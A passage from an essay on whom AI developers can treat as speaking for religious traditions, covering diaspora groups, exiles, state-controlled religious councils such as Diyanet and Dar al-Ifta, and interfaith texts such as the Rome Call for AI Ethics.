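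Evidence from practice can correct some of this and test claims that philosophers have left as guesses. Matolino and Kwindingwi say that the conditions for ubuntu have largely disappeared. Metz has a "hunch" that a poll would show most people in South Africa still believe in it. Both could be right, since people can accept an ideal they no longer have the means to live by. An interviewer could ask people in Johannesburg and in a village when they last looked after a neighbour's child, whether a stranger could expect a meal from them, and whether they would be ashamed to refuse. The answers would need careful interpretation. In May 2008, mobs in South Africa killed 62 people, many of them migrants from other African countries. The killings are strong evidence that South Africans do not always welcome strangers, but weaker evidence about whether they think they should.

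Relying on practice is also a problem when a tradition has no membership, because somebody needs a theory to decide which practices belong to it. In 2021, a developer that watched Korean families would have concluded that Confucian duty requires pancakes. Reading only Zhu Xi would have led it to the opposite conclusion, without explaining why a mother-in-law might be upset if there were none. A developer needs to study both the practices and the ideas, and should keep the two separate. Advocates can say what the ideas imply, but a claim about what "Koreans believe" or "Africans value" needs evidence from Koreans or Africans.

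### Can anyone argue from the texts?

Some would say such traditions need no spokesperson. Confucius held no priestly office, and anyone may open the *Analects* and defend a reading of it by pointing to passages. A Finnish engineer who has a better account of *wu-wei* than a professor does can publish it without anyone's permission. On this view the lack of an institution is an advantage, because nobody can withdraw a Confucian's licence to teach, as Rome withdrew Küng's.

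A company that uses a tradition as a source of practical wisdom doesn't need to settle who speaks for it. For example, it can borrow Metz's idea, drawn from ubuntu, that wrong acts are unfriendly, and test whether this makes a model behave better.

Arguing from texts works less well as a way to find out what a tradition holds. Ubuntu has no founding text, so arguing from "the texts" usually means arguing from academic papers. Daoist priests pass on much of their ritual knowledge at ordination, where outside readers cannot check it. Even the *Analects* is less open than it looks, because most foreigners depend on a translator. Many English versions translate its central virtue, *ren*, as "benevolence" or "humaneness", but Ames and Rosemont use "authoritative conduct", so their readers absorb part of the translators' interpretation before they start to argue.

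The Korean woman most needs to know whether her husband's family will feel that she has honoured their dead, and the texts also cannot settle that. She can learn from a model that Zhu Xi asked for light food and that Seonggyungwan would accept fried chicken, but the model would need information about the family from her.

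## Diaspora organisations and communities in the homeland

A diaspora is a population that has settled outside its homeland and keeps ties with it. A company in San Francisco that wants to hear from a tradition's adherents will often find it easier to ask members of the diaspora than people in the homeland. About 3 million Hindus live in the United States, roughly one in 400 of the world's Hindus, and American companies are far more likely to meet them than Hindus elsewhere.

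Diaspora organisations are near the AI companies and work in English. Most are registered charities, with a board that can sign agreements and staff who answer email. Many also exist to deal with American institutions. The Sikh Coalition began after the attacks of September 2001, when Americans assaulted Sikhs whom they mistook for Muslims. Its lawyers have since challenged employers and the US Army over turbans and beards. Such groups know how to get a large organisation to change a policy, a skill that the man who reads scripture in a village temple in Punjab has never needed.

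The Sikh Coalition and the Hindu Temple Society of North America, which runs a Ganesha temple in Queens, took part in the Faith-AI roundtable in New York. IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* gives the fullest list of participants, though not a complete one, and it includes no organisation based in India. It omits both the elected committee that manages Punjab's historic Sikh temples and the Akal Takht in Amritsar, whose head issues edicts to Sikhs worldwide. The organisers planned a later meeting in India, but in Bengaluru, a technology hub about 2,000 kilometres from Amritsar.

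HinduTone's *Divine Wisdom Guiding Artificial Intelligence* (2026) told its Hindu readers that the AI executives were "seeking the blessings of Sanatan Dharma", a name many Hindus use for their whole religion. A temple society in Queens cannot give that blessing on behalf of 1.2 billion Hindus, and neither IBTimes UK nor The Philadelphia Inquirer suggests that anyone asked for it.

### A monk from New York

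The Hindu monk Anthropic consulted, Swami Sarvapriyananda, is minister of the Vedanta Society of New York. He belongs to the Ramakrishna Order, which has its headquarters near Kolkata and posts monks abroad. His superiors there can recall him, so he has a closer link to India than most diaspora leaders do. But the order is one of a great many in Hinduism. In the 1980s it argued in court that it was a separate religion, largely to keep the state government out of its colleges. India's Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1995.

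According to Ramesh, Sarvapriyananda told a panel at Oxford in August 2026 that Anthropic had invited him to talk about "AI and consciousness and ethics", and that he then visited groups in San Francisco twice. On this account, Anthropic wanted help with a philosophical problem and did not ask him what Hindus believe. He was a good choice for that because his school of Vedanta distinguishes consciousness from the mind, so it can already describe a machine that reasons without being aware of anything. *Monk Explores AI's Potential, Warns Of Its Deeper Implications* (Mohan, 2026) reports that Sarvapriyananda thinks AI lacks consciousness. He nonetheless told a summit in New Delhi that people should treat it as a person, according to *AI could be humanity's 4th great ego shock* (IANS, 2026).

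Other Hindus might have raised different issues. BAPS, a devotional movement with large temples in India and America, teaches that souls are forever distinct from God, whereas Sarvapriyananda's school holds that they are ultimately one with the divine. IANS's *'AI only invention going to change things within us'* (2026) reports that a BAPS monk who discussed AI that same week emphasised how it could change the way people think, behave and form relationships.

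Sarvapriyananda has talked publicly about the meetings, which gives other Hindus a chance to question him. But he signed a nondisclosure agreement and has kept to it, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco dinner and 'morality push'* (2026), so they cannot question him about everything that was discussed.

### Hinduism for sixth-graders

Rival groups have already fought over who may describe Hinduism to an American institution. Sixth-grade pupils in California learn about ancient India, and the state invites comments on their textbooks. Christian, Jewish and Muslim groups had commented for years before two Hindu groups, the Vedic Foundation and the Hindu Education Foundation, did the same in 2005, asking for about 170 changes. Some corrected plain mistakes, such as a caption that described a Muslim at prayer as a Brahmin. Others altered the history, such as a request to replace one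 textbook's statement that men in ancient India "had many more rights than women" with a statement that men had different duties and rights.

The state's education department asked a retired historian, Shiva Bajpai, to review the changes, and he approved nearly all of them. The Vedic Foundation had proposed him as an independent scholar, but he turned out to belong to a closely affiliated organisation. Michael Witzel, a professor of Sanskrit at Harvard, then sent the state a letter of protest signed by 47 academics.

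Several Dalit organisations also objected, telling the state that the changes played down caste discrimination. Dalits belong to the castes that other Hindus used to call untouchable. Bose (2006), in *Textbook Tempest in California*, complained that the most conservative Hindus had had some success in claiming to represent all Indian Americans. The Hindu Education Foundation operated under the American counterpart of the RSS, India's main Hindu nationalist organisation. But some of its opponents' claims to represent a community also needed checking. The president of the Dalit Freedom Network, for instance, also led the All India Christian Council, although most Dalits in India are Hindus.

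In March 2006 the state board accepted about 70 of the proposed changes but rejected the major ones on caste and women's rights. But the foundations did have a real grievance. A high-school student near Houston told the Wall Street Journal that she used to deny being Hindu because textbooks made rare practices such as burning widows sound common.

The dispute returned in 2016, when California was revising its curriculum. The Hindu American Foundation (HAF), an advocacy group founded in 2003, wanted to replace "Untouchables" with "socially ostracized and economically disadvantaged communities". South Asian Histories for All, a coalition that described itself as inter-caste and multi-faith, wanted the state to keep the history of caste and use the word "Dalit". Some academics also proposed changing "India" to "South Asia" in 24 places, partly because some of the land is now in Pakistan. HAF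 responded with a campaign called "Don't Erase India", and its supporters gathered more than 25,000 signatures. Even if all the signatories were American Hindus, they would make up only about 1% of that population. The state kept "India" and adopted "Dalit".

An opinion piece in Scroll.in, an Indian news site, asked why people trust academics who are neither Hindu nor Indian over believers. The question is fair, but answering it would not have helped California's officials, because there were Hindus and academics on both sides of the dispute.

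The Hindu groups also asked the state to delete a description of Guru Nanak, the founder of Sikhism, as a reformer who challenged Brahmins and the caste order. The Sikh Coalition objected, and the state kept the description in its curriculum. National Geographic then left Nanak's opposition to caste out of its textbook, which credited a HAF employee as "reviewer of religious content". HAF confirmed that it had worked directly with all but two of the publishers. Nobody has shown that the reviewer caused the omission. But the Sikh Coalition had no chance to answer HAF in its private work with publishers, as it had at the state's public hearing. AI companies also hold most of their consultations in private.

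### Caste at Google and in Sacramento

Dalits make up about a sixth of India's population. In 2003, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that they and other lower castes made up only 1.5 percent of Indian immigrants in the United States. An American company that asks its Indian staff about caste will therefore hear mainly from people who have never faced caste discrimination.

In April 2022 Thenmozhi Soundararajan, who directs the Dalit rights organisation Equality Labs, was due to speak to Google News employees about caste. Some Google employees wrote to managers and to a mailing list of about 8,000 South Asian colleagues, calling her anti-Hindu. Google cancelled the talk. A spokeswoman said that caste discrimination had no place at the company but that the talk was "creating division and rancor". Tanuja Gupta, the manager who had invited her, resigned after the company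 investigated her conduct.

An employer has good reason to avoid a talk that sets its staff against one another. But a rule of dropping divisive speakers favours whichever group has more employees, and Dalits were outnumbered at Google. The episode also shows that diaspora influence does not depend on formal consultations, since engineers can complain to a vice-president without any organisation's help.

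The following year California's legislature passed SB 403, which would have named caste in the state's ban on discrimination by ancestry. Equality Labs and other Dalit organisations argued that managers who had never heard of caste would not recognise a complaint about it, and some activists fasted in Sacramento in support of the bill. HAF replied that caste discrimination is wrong and contrary to Hindu teaching, but that existing law covered it. It added that Americans associate caste with Hindus, so the new wording would expose Indian employees to suspicion. Neither side had the whole community behind it, since Hindus for Human Rights supported the bill and a network of Dalit and lower-caste Americans opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2023 because he considered existing law sufficient, a reason that did not settle who spoke for Hindus.

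Each side also had a survey. Equality Labs reported in 2018 that two-thirds of the Dalits who answered its questionnaire had been treated unfairly at work because of their caste. It recruited respondents through community networks, which probably over-represented people with something to report. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace surveyed 1,200 Indian Americans in 2020 and found that 5 percent had experienced caste discrimination. Its sample was better, but about half the Hindus in it named no caste, and more than eight in ten of those who did were upper-caste. The sample must have included very few Dalits, so the 5 percent figure is weak evidence of how often Dalits face discrimination.

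### Long-distance nationalism

A minority that has to explain itself to teachers and employers needs a short account of its religion that outsiders will respect. In *A Place at the Multicultural Table*, the sociologist Prema Kurien describes the resulting "American Hinduism" as more organised, politicised and standardised than Hinduism in India. Its adherents still disagree on politics. For *Claiming Citizenship* (2025), Kurien interviewed 158 leaders and activists from more than 55 South Asian advocacy organisations and found that their race, caste, religion and generation led them to different kinds of activism.

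Some of these organisations also try to influence events in India. In the early 1990s the political scientist Benedict Anderson called this kind of politics long-distance nationalism. Cheap flights, telephones and bank transfers allow emigrants to take part in conflicts in the country they left. They can fund a campaign there, but they pay no taxes to its government and will not be living there if the campaign ends in violence. Anderson called such politics "radically unaccountable". In one of his examples, prosperous Sikhs in Melbourne and Chicago supported the fight for an independent Sikh state, while the people who died in that fight were mostly in Punjab.

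Advice to an AI company can work in a similar way. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether caste is part of Hinduism. HAF says caste discrimination is not essential to Hinduism. Many Dalits instead follow B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit lawyer who led the drafting of India's constitution. He blamed Hindu scripture for caste, publicly burned a Hindu law book in 1927 and became a Buddhist in 1956. If a developer adopts HAF's answer, Hindu children in New Jersey may have an easier time at school, but about 200 million Dalits in India get a model that treats their main complaint as a misunderstanding. The chatbot that told a Bangladeshi Hindu that caste depends on "qualities and duties" gave a similar answer, though nothing suggests that a diaspora group was responsible.

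Anderson's criticism also applies to Equality Labs, since Dalits in Bihar did not elect its leaders either. But living abroad does not make a person's views wrong. Emigrants can raise abuses that powerful people at home would prefer to keep quiet, and a Hindu in New Jersey is as much an adherent as one in Varanasi.

### When only exiles can speak

The safety that worried Anderson allows people from some communities to testify honestly. In 2015 a Tibetan shopkeeper named Tashi Wangchuk told the New York Times on camera that Chinese schools were letting the Tibetan language die. Chinese police arrested him two months later, and a court sentenced him to five years in prison for inciting separatism. A developer that interviewed Tibetans in Lhasa about their religion would get guarded answers or put people in danger.

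Tibetan exiles' representatives also have better authorisation than most diaspora bodies. Exiles elect a parliament in Dharamshala, in northern India, which reserves seats for each of Tibet's three historical provinces and for its main religious schools. But only exiles can vote, and they number well under 200,000, compared with more than 6 million Tibetans in China. Their knowledge of Tibet is also going out of date. Before 2008, two or three thousand Tibetans escaped each year with recent news, but now only a few dozen do. Many younger exiles were born in India and have never seen Tibet.

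Iran's Baha'is are in a similar position. The authorities have executed more than 200 of them since the 1979 revolution and banned their elected institutions in 1983. The Baha'i International Community, which attended the New York roundtable, has some claim to speak for them because it represents a worldwide body that Baha'is elsewhere elect in several stages. But it has to be careful, because Iranian courts have treated contact with the Baha'i world centre, which is in Haifa, as spying for Israel. A company that messaged Baha'is in Shiraz to check the organisation's account could get them arrested.

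Exiles have their own interests, since governments and donors respond to accounts of persecution. They also disagree with each other, as when the Dalai Lama asks for autonomy within China while the Tibetan Youth Congress wants independence. A developer should hear both positions, and it would be unreasonable to reject exile testimony just because nobody in Lhasa has confirmed it.

### How far a diaspora body's claim reaches

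A developer should first check whom a claim is about. If the Hindu American Foundation (HAF) reports that classmates mock Hindu children in Texas, it is describing people it works with, and the developer needs to make only the usual checks. If it explains what caste means in Hinduism, the claim also covers people in Bihar who have never heard of HAF, and the developer needs evidence that includes them.

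Oversight by an authority in the homeland provides some of that evidence. The Ramakrishna Order's headquarters can correct Sarvapriyananda if he misstates its teaching, so his account holds in Kolkata as well as New York. The Sikh Coalition has no such oversight from Punjab.

Where no such link exists, the developer can ask people in the homeland who do not depend on the diaspora body, starting with those who would lose most if that body were wrong. This is easy on caste, because Dalits in India have their own political parties, newspapers and scholars, so an American company has no excuse for consulting only Americans. Where asking would endanger people, the developer can compare rival exile groups with one another and with people who left recently. It should then record that nobody inside the country could speak freely.

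These checks would change some ordinary answers. Suppose a user asks whether Sikh women may lead the singing of hymns. Women often do in American temples, and the Sikh code of conduct does not forbid it. But only men sing in the inner sanctum of the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest Sikh site, and Sikhs have argued about this for decades. A developer that consulted only American Sikhs might train a model to answer yes, and a young woman in Amritsar would recognise that the developer had consulted no one there.

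## State-controlled religious bodies

A developer learns less by checking a diaspora group's claims with a homeland authority that the government controls. This problem will come up more often because the organisers of the New York roundtable plan further meetings in China and Abu Dhabi.

### How governments control religious bodies

The most direct way for a state to control a religious body is to appoint its leaders. Saudi Arabia's king appoints the members of the Council of Senior Scholars, the country's highest religious body, by royal decree (Saudipedia, *Council of Senior Scholars*, 2025). Turkey's president appoints the head of Diyanet, the state directorate that runs the country's mosques. Egypt's president appoints the Grand Mufti, who leads the state fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta. China has official associations for each of its five recognised religions, which elect their own leaders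 but are supervised by a Communist Party department when they do so.

Paying the clergy gives a government control over people it did not choose. Turkey's Diyanet employs more than 100,000 people, and the country's imams are civil servants it can transfer or dismiss. Within a week of the failed coup of July 2016, Diyanet suspended hundreds of its staff.

States also use licensing to control religious scholars they do not employ. Chinese clergy must appear on a national register, and regulations from 2021 require them to support the Communist Party's leadership. In 2010 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia limited public fatwas to scholars he had approved. The authorities then blocked IslamQA.info, a website that later became a main source for the IslamTrust answer key.

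Some governments also write sermons. Diyanet issues one each week for mosques across Turkey. Serhat Eren, a member of parliament from the mainly Kurdish city of Diyarbakır, complained that Diyanet publishes these sermons in many foreign languages but not in Kurdish, which millions of Turkish citizens speak at home. In Egypt, the ministry that runs the mosques told imams in 2016 to read out a standard text, but it backed down after senior scholars at al-Azhar, a centre of Sunni learning in Cairo, objected.

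### What official bodies have said about AI

The Saudi government used its control of sermons to spread a message about AI in July 2025. According to Okaz (2025), a Saudi newspaper, the minister of Islamic affairs told preachers throughout the kingdom to devote one Friday's sermon to AI, thanking God for it and warning against using it for faked recordings, slander and invented fatwas. Okaz also reports that the minister has called it a big mistake to rely on AI for fatwas, especially about the pilgrimage to Mecca.

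The Council of Senior Scholars has been less prominent on AI than the minister. Ajel News' *Council of Senior Scholars holds 99th session in Taif under grand mufti* (2026) reports that royal authorities, government bodies and the state's fatwa committee supplied the topics for the council's August meeting, and does not mention AI. The main Saudi document on AI ethics, ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), comes from an intergovernmental organisation and the Saudi state's data authority. Fifty-three countries approved it in March 2025. Governments consented to the charter, as they did to UNESCO's recommendation, but this does not show that Muslims consent to it.

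Egypt's official scholars have said the most about AI. In September 2025 a man asked whether he was allowed to get religious rulings from AI apps, as he often did. The Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, replied in a fatwa on Dar al-Ifta's website that AI is permissible in itself and that whether using a tool is permissible depends on the purpose. But he ruled that nobody may rely on AI for a fatwa, because no program yet has a mufti's full training or can adjust a ruling to the time, place and person. In January 2026 Dar al-Ifta also ruled against relying on ChatGPT and similar tools to interpret the Quran, according to Aaj News' *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026).

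Other officials in Egypt's religious establishment agree. The secretary-general of al-Azhar's Islamic Research Academy called surrender to AI's claims one of the leading new problems of belief, the newspaper Veto reported in July 2026. On 1 December the secretary-general of the Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs, a government body, said that AI tools are not an approved religious reference, according to the newspaper Al-Shorouk.

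These scholars have an interest in the matter because chatbots draw questions away from muftis. At a conference in August 2025, Dar al-Ifta and its guests called official fatwa institutions a "fortified shield" against erroneous rulings and urged the public to consult accredited institutions. They also wanted AI tools that serve "moderate fatwa". Dar al-Ifta's *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* (2025) thanks President Sisi at the start and at the end. The Egyptian state has a large say in who counts as moderate, so a developer that adopted the word would adopt some of the government's judgements about its opponents. Ayyad's argument that a fatwa depends on circumstances is still sound, and researchers with no tie to Egypt have left fatwas out of their tests for the same reason.

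In Turkey, academics use Diyanet's rulings to mark chatbots' answers. Çınar and Ekinci's *Yapay Zekâ Tabanlı Uygulamaların Dini Soruları Cevaplama Yetenekleri* judges two versions of ChatGPT against the decisions of Diyanet's High Council or, where the council had not ruled, against classical legal works. Yiğit and Şimşek's *Content Analysis of AI’s Responses to Family-Related Religious Questions* (2025) makes a similar comparison for questions about family life. Such tests show only whether a chatbot agrees with Diyanet and are of little use to Turkey's Alevis, whose houses of worship Diyanet does not recognise as such. Outsiders also cannot easily check how the council reaches its decisions. Ahmet Faruk Çelik, who wrote about AI and fatwas after speaking at a Diyanet conference, found no written account of the council's procedure and had to rely on one of its experts.

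Senior Chinese monks have kept to less controversial topics. At a state-backed forum in March 2025, they joined foreign Buddhists in praising the digitisation of scriptures, according to Hu's state newspaper report, *Modern technology helping spread wisdom of ancient religious texts* (2025). The government has more ambitious plans for the technology. In June 2026, its religious affairs administration published an article about a university computing centre that is to use generative AI to find online religious content that departs from the Party's line. *China planning algorithm to control religions vs Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) describes the article. It was published by AsiaNews, a Catholic agency that often criticises Beijing, but the article it describes is the government's own.

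### Two Panchen Lamas

The Panchen Lama is one of the most senior figures in Tibetan Buddhism. Tibetans believe that each Panchen Lama is reborn as a child. By tradition, he and the Dalai Lama help to recognise each other's reincarnations.

The tenth Panchen Lama died in 1989. The abbot of his monastery, Chadrel Rinpoche, led the official search for his reincarnation but quietly consulted the exiled Dalai Lama. On 14 May 1995 the Dalai Lama announced that the new Panchen Lama was Gedhun Choekyi Nyima, a six-year-old boy in Tibet. Three days later the Chinese authorities took the boy and his family away, and he has not appeared in public since. The Chinese government says he is now a graduate with a job and does not want to be disturbed. A court sentenced the abbot to six years in prison.

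That November, Chinese officials held a ceremony in Lhasa at which a lama drew the name of another small boy, Gyaltsen Norbu, from a golden urn. A Chinese emperor had introduced this method in the 1790s. Arjia Rinpoche, an abbot who attended and later fled to the United States, wrote that an official had admitted to fixing the draw. Gyaltsen Norbu became a vice-president of the Buddhist Association of China in 2010.

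In the Panchen Lama dispute, the Chinese state appointed one claimant and removed the other. A developer that asked the Buddhist Association of China who the Panchen Lama is could expect only one answer, because any member who gave the other would risk prison. Exiles mostly reject Gyaltsen Norbu, the state's appointee, but nobody can find out how many Tibetans in Tibet accept him. A chatbot can still answer the question accurately if it names both men and says who recognised each.

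The dispute extends to the succession of the Dalai Lama, who said in July 2025 that only his own foundation may recognise his successor. Beijing insists on its right of approval. There may one day be two Dalai Lamas, and an AI company that has chosen to consult the Chinese association on Buddhism will then have to decide whether to accept the association's position.

### Councils that democracies made and dropped

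Democratic governments rarely imprison clergy, but they also like to deal with a single body that represents a religion. France has several million Muslims, and in the early 2000s their mosques belonged to rival federations with ties to Algeria, Morocco, Turkey or the Muslim Brotherhood. In 2003 the interior minister, Nicolas Sarkozy, brought the federations together in the French Council of the Muslim Faith. Delegates from mosques elected its members, and each mosque's number of delegates depended on its floor area. Sarkozy had arranged before the vote for the rector of the Paris Mosque to be president, although the rector's federation then came third.

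The council was too close to the state to win over ordinary Muslims. Those who did not attend a mosque had no vote, and a 2016 survey by the Institut Montaigne, a think tank, found that about two-thirds of French Muslims did not know of the council. It was also too divided to deliver what the state wanted, and it lost the government's support after President Macron demanded a charter of principles that rejected political Islam and foreign interference. Three federations refused to sign in January 2021, others then walked out, and by the end of the year the interior minister considered the council dead. In February 2022 the government opened a forum instead, and local officials chose many of its participants.

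The Muslim Council of Britain had stronger roots. Muslim organisations founded it in 1997, after ministers had encouraged them to find a common voice, and several hundred mosques and associations joined. Relations with the government cooled when the council opposed the Iraq war and stayed away from Holocaust Memorial Day. In March 2009 the communities secretary, Hazel Blears, demanded the resignation of its deputy leader, Daud Abdullah. He had signed a declaration about Gaza that ministers read as supporting attacks on the Royal Navy if it intercepted weapons. He rejected that reading. The council kept him, and the government broke off relations. Ministers restored some contact in January 2010, but later governments have mostly avoided dealing with the council.

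In a 2007 poll for Policy Exchange, a centre-right think tank critical of the council, only 6 percent of British Muslims felt that the council represented their views. But the council's refusal to dismiss Abdullah showed that the government did not control it. A company that stopped consulting the council in 2009 because ministers no longer talked to it would have done so just when there was new evidence of the council's independence.

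### Are state bodies worth consulting?

State bodies strongly influence what believers learn. Al-Azhar runs a school system with roughly two million pupils, and worshippers in Anatolia hear Diyanet's sermons every Friday. A model that excluded these bodies' views would misrepresent what many Muslims consider normal. Some of their members are eminent scholars whom believers would consult regardless of who employed them. Dar al-Ifta's international secretariat has brought together 111 fatwa institutions.

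The case against relying on state-controlled religious bodies is that when a government punishes dissent, scholars' agreement with it doesn't show what they believe. In September 2017, Saudi police arrested Salman al-Awdah, a preacher with millions of followers, shortly after he welcomed a possible reconciliation with Qatar. Prosecutors later sought the death penalty for him. Other scholars who saw this have good reason to endorse government policies even if they disagree with them.

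A scholar's endorsement of his government's AI policy is weak evidence of his real view if he would probably have been too afraid to dissent. Suppose a developer thinks the scholar is equally likely to agree or disagree with the policy. The scholar endorses it if he agrees, and if he disagrees, fear leads him to endorse it anyway with probability *q*. The chance that a scholar who endorses the policy really agrees with it is then 1 / (1 + *q*). If one dissenter in five endorses it out of fear, that chance is 83 percent. If 19 in 20 do, it is 51 percent, so the developer has learned almost nothing. Asking ten more members of the same council would hardly help, because they all face the same pressure. Open disagreement would be strong evidence that a scholar really disagrees.

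The value of *q* depends on how much the government cares about the subject. Governments care a great deal about protest, surveillance and who counts as an extremist, but little about how a traveller should shorten her prayers, so a state jurist's answer about prayer is about as good as any other jurist's. A developer can therefore use state bodies for ordinary religious law and for evidence of what people are officially taught. On political questions, it should consider the body's reasons, which others can check, and give the endorsement little weight.

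### Testing a body's independence

Outsiders can usually check three signs of state control: who appoints and dismisses the leaders, who pays them, and whether the body has ever contradicted the government and kept its position afterwards. The third is the most informative. The Church of England does badly on the first, because the king appoints its bishops on the prime minister's advice. But in 2022 every bishop in the House of Lords signed a letter condemning the government's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, and none of them lost their post for it.

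President Mubarak of Egypt appointed the present Grand Imam of al-Azhar, Ahmed el-Tayeb, in 2010. Since then the law has given al-Azhar's senior scholars the power to elect his successor, and the 2014 constitution forbids anyone to dismiss him. The state funds al-Azhar. In 2017 President Sisi proposed that a husband's spoken divorce should no longer count unless he registered it. Al-Azhar's senior scholars unanimously rejected the idea, and el-Tayeb is still in office. Because al-Azhar can refuse the government on family law, its agreement on that subject is some evidence of what its scholars believe. It has shown less independence in politics. When Sisi, then head of the army, announced the overthrow of the elected president in July 2013, el-Tayeb appeared beside him. Independence from the state also does not make al-Azhar tolerant of other Muslims. In 2015 a court jailed the television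 presenter Islam Behery for contempt of religion after al-Azhar had complained about his programme.

The king of Saudi Arabia appoints the members of the Council of Senior Scholars and can remove them, and the state pays them. In 1992 King Fahd removed seven members who had not signed a statement condemning a petition for reform. In 2009 King Abdullah dismissed Saad al-Shithri within days after he criticised a new university where men and women would study together.

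The council's secretary-general, Fahd al-Majed, reviewed its record at an Interior Ministry conference in 2026, according to Okaz (2026). His examples included its approval of foreign troops to liberate Kuwait, its warning against unrest during the Arab Spring and its statement on the Muslim Brotherhood. In all three cases, the council sided with the government. Al-Majed maintains that its decisions rest on evidence from Islamic law that critics have not answered. He may be right about some of the decisions, which a developer can read and judge. But he also warned that casting doubt on official fatwa bodies opens the way to extremist ideas, which makes it hard for a Saudi jurist to publish a rebuttal. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) found that the state relies on the council for religious legitimacy and tolerates some of its odder fatwas in return.

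The council's statements are therefore good evidence of official Saudi teaching, but its support for a Saudi policy on AI would add little evidence beyond the policy itself. The council and al-Azhar both belong to systems whose officials tell believers not to take fatwas from chatbots. A developer could check whether Sunni jurists hold that view freely by asking muftis in South Africa or Britain, who can answer either way without losing a state salary.

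## Interfaith coalitions as collective spokespeople

A developer that doubts a state-appointed council may feel safer with a statement jointly signed by many religious bodies. An Israeli rabbi, a sheikh from Abu Dhabi and a Vatican archbishop do not answer to the same government, so their agreement seems to count for more than any one endorsement, though how much more depends on how they reached it.

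The convener of an interfaith coalition chooses the participants, place and date, and often finds the money. One person or a small office usually writes the first draft. Participants whom the convener needs to keep can get a clause removed by threatening to leave, while the others can only sign or stay away. Some signatories commit an organisation, while others sign only for themselves. Outsiders see the final text and the list of names, but seldom the deleted clauses.

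### The Global Ethic of 1993

The best-known interfaith text on ethics comes from the Parliament of the World's Religions, a gathering of several thousand people in Chicago in 1993. Its organisers asked Hans Küng to draft a statement of the moral rules that religions share. Rome had withdrawn his licence to teach as a Catholic theologian more than a decade earlier. He consulted scholars of several religions, and the organisers revised his draft. The resulting *Declaration Toward a Global Ethic* starts from the golden rule and the demand that people treat every human being humanely. It sets out four commitments: to non-violence and respect for life, to a just economic order, to tolerance and truthfulness, and to equal rights and partnership between men and women.

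Küng kept the word "God" out of the declaration because it would have excluded Buddhists. The declaration refers instead to "an Ultimate Reality", a term few people use for what they worship. His concern was justified, since a group of Buddhist leaders complained during the gathering that speakers kept describing all religions as religions of God. But Chicago's Greek Orthodox diocese withdrew from the event because it included groups that did not believe in God.

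Non-violence was also contentious, because some participants thought their religion allowed or even required them to fight in self-defence. The text says that political leaders should seek "the most non-violent, peaceful solutions possible", but also that a peaceful international order needs protection against violent people, so both pacifists and those who accept the use of force could agree to it.

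Other critics found the language Western. Küng presented his commitments as ancient directives common to the great traditions, but he worded them like the Ten Commandments, beginning with "You shall not kill". In fairness to Küng, the basic Buddhist precepts also forbid killing, stealing, lying and sexual misconduct. This defense works less well for Confucians, who are more likely to begin with a son's duties to his father.

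More than 140 leaders, including the Dalai Lama, signed the declaration. Most had little say over the wording because the organisers presented them with a finished text. After some delegates objected, the organisers called it an "initial declaration". It does not mention abortion, contraception or euthanasia, on which religions disagree both internally and with one another.

### How much can seven traditions agree on?

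A simple calculation shows why common texts shrink. Suppose seven traditions send one delegate each, and each delegate would accept any given clause with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If every delegate has a veto, the chance that a clause survives is

0.8^7 ≈ 0.21.

A draft of 100 clauses would therefore lose about 79, even though each delegate accepted 80. With eleven traditions, only about nine clauses would be left.

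Real delegates' decisions are correlated, because some clauses are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. Suppose three-quarters of the clauses are easy, and each delegate accepts these with probability 0.95. The rest are contested, and each delegate accepts those with probability 0.35. The average is still 0.8, but the share of clauses that survives is now

0.75 × 0.95^7 + 0.25 × 0.35^7 ≈ 0.52.

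The common text is more than twice as long, but nearly all its clauses are easy ones. All seven delegates accept a contested clause less than once in a thousand times. Correlation can also shorten the text. If each delegate objected to a different fifth of the draft, five delegates could delete all of it.

Delegates are more likely to accept a clause if its wording is vague. If redrafting raises each delegate's chance of accepting a clause from 0.8 to 0.97, all seven accept about 81 percent of the clauses. But they may accept a clause without agreeing on what it means. A bishop and a humanist can both promise to protect the dignity of the dying, although the bishop means that doctors must not help a patient to die and the humanist means that they may.

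The convener of an interfaith coalition chooses its delegates. Each delegate is one person from a tradition whose members disagree, so if one Sunni jurist rejects a clause, the convener can invite another who might accept it. Agreement among delegates chosen this way is weak evidence that their traditions agree.

### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The most widely signed interfaith text on AI, the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), began with only one religious signatory. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that mainly studies medical ethics, issued it on 28 February 2020. The other first signatories were Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry. The text quotes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and never mentions God or scripture. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability,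 and security and privacy. Microsoft and IBM were among the companies the principles were meant to guide, so the wording had to be acceptable to them as well.

Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Rome Call in January 2023. The Vatican (2023) announced that "three representatives of the three Abrahamic religions" would sign a document the academy had already issued, so the newcomers endorsed the text rather than negotiating it. The Jewish signatory, Eliezer Simha Weisz, sat on the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. The Muslim signatory, Abdallah bin Bayyah, is a respected jurist who leads the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and, according to the Rome Call website, chairs the fatwa council of the United Arab Emirates.

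Both men therefore held posts in state bodies, and a coalition of state bodies is still exposed to state influence. *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Vatican’s Pontifical Academy for Life discuss cooperation* (2026), a report from the UAE's state news agency published by Aletihad, places the forum's work on AI "within the framework of the UAE’s vision". As with a single state council, this influence would matter most if the coalition took a position on a political subject such as surveillance.

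In July 2024 the academy took the Rome Call to Hiroshima for a two-day meeting it organised with the Abu Dhabi forum, the Chief Rabbinate's interreligious commission and Religions for Peace Japan. Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian, Baha'i and other leaders signed it in the Peace Memorial Park. The Vatican's press release, *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), counts eleven world religions and sixteen new signatories. It cites a Pew figure that 85 percent of people identify with a religion, adds that leaders of all major religions have signed, and concludes that the Rome Call platform is "representative of most people on the planet".

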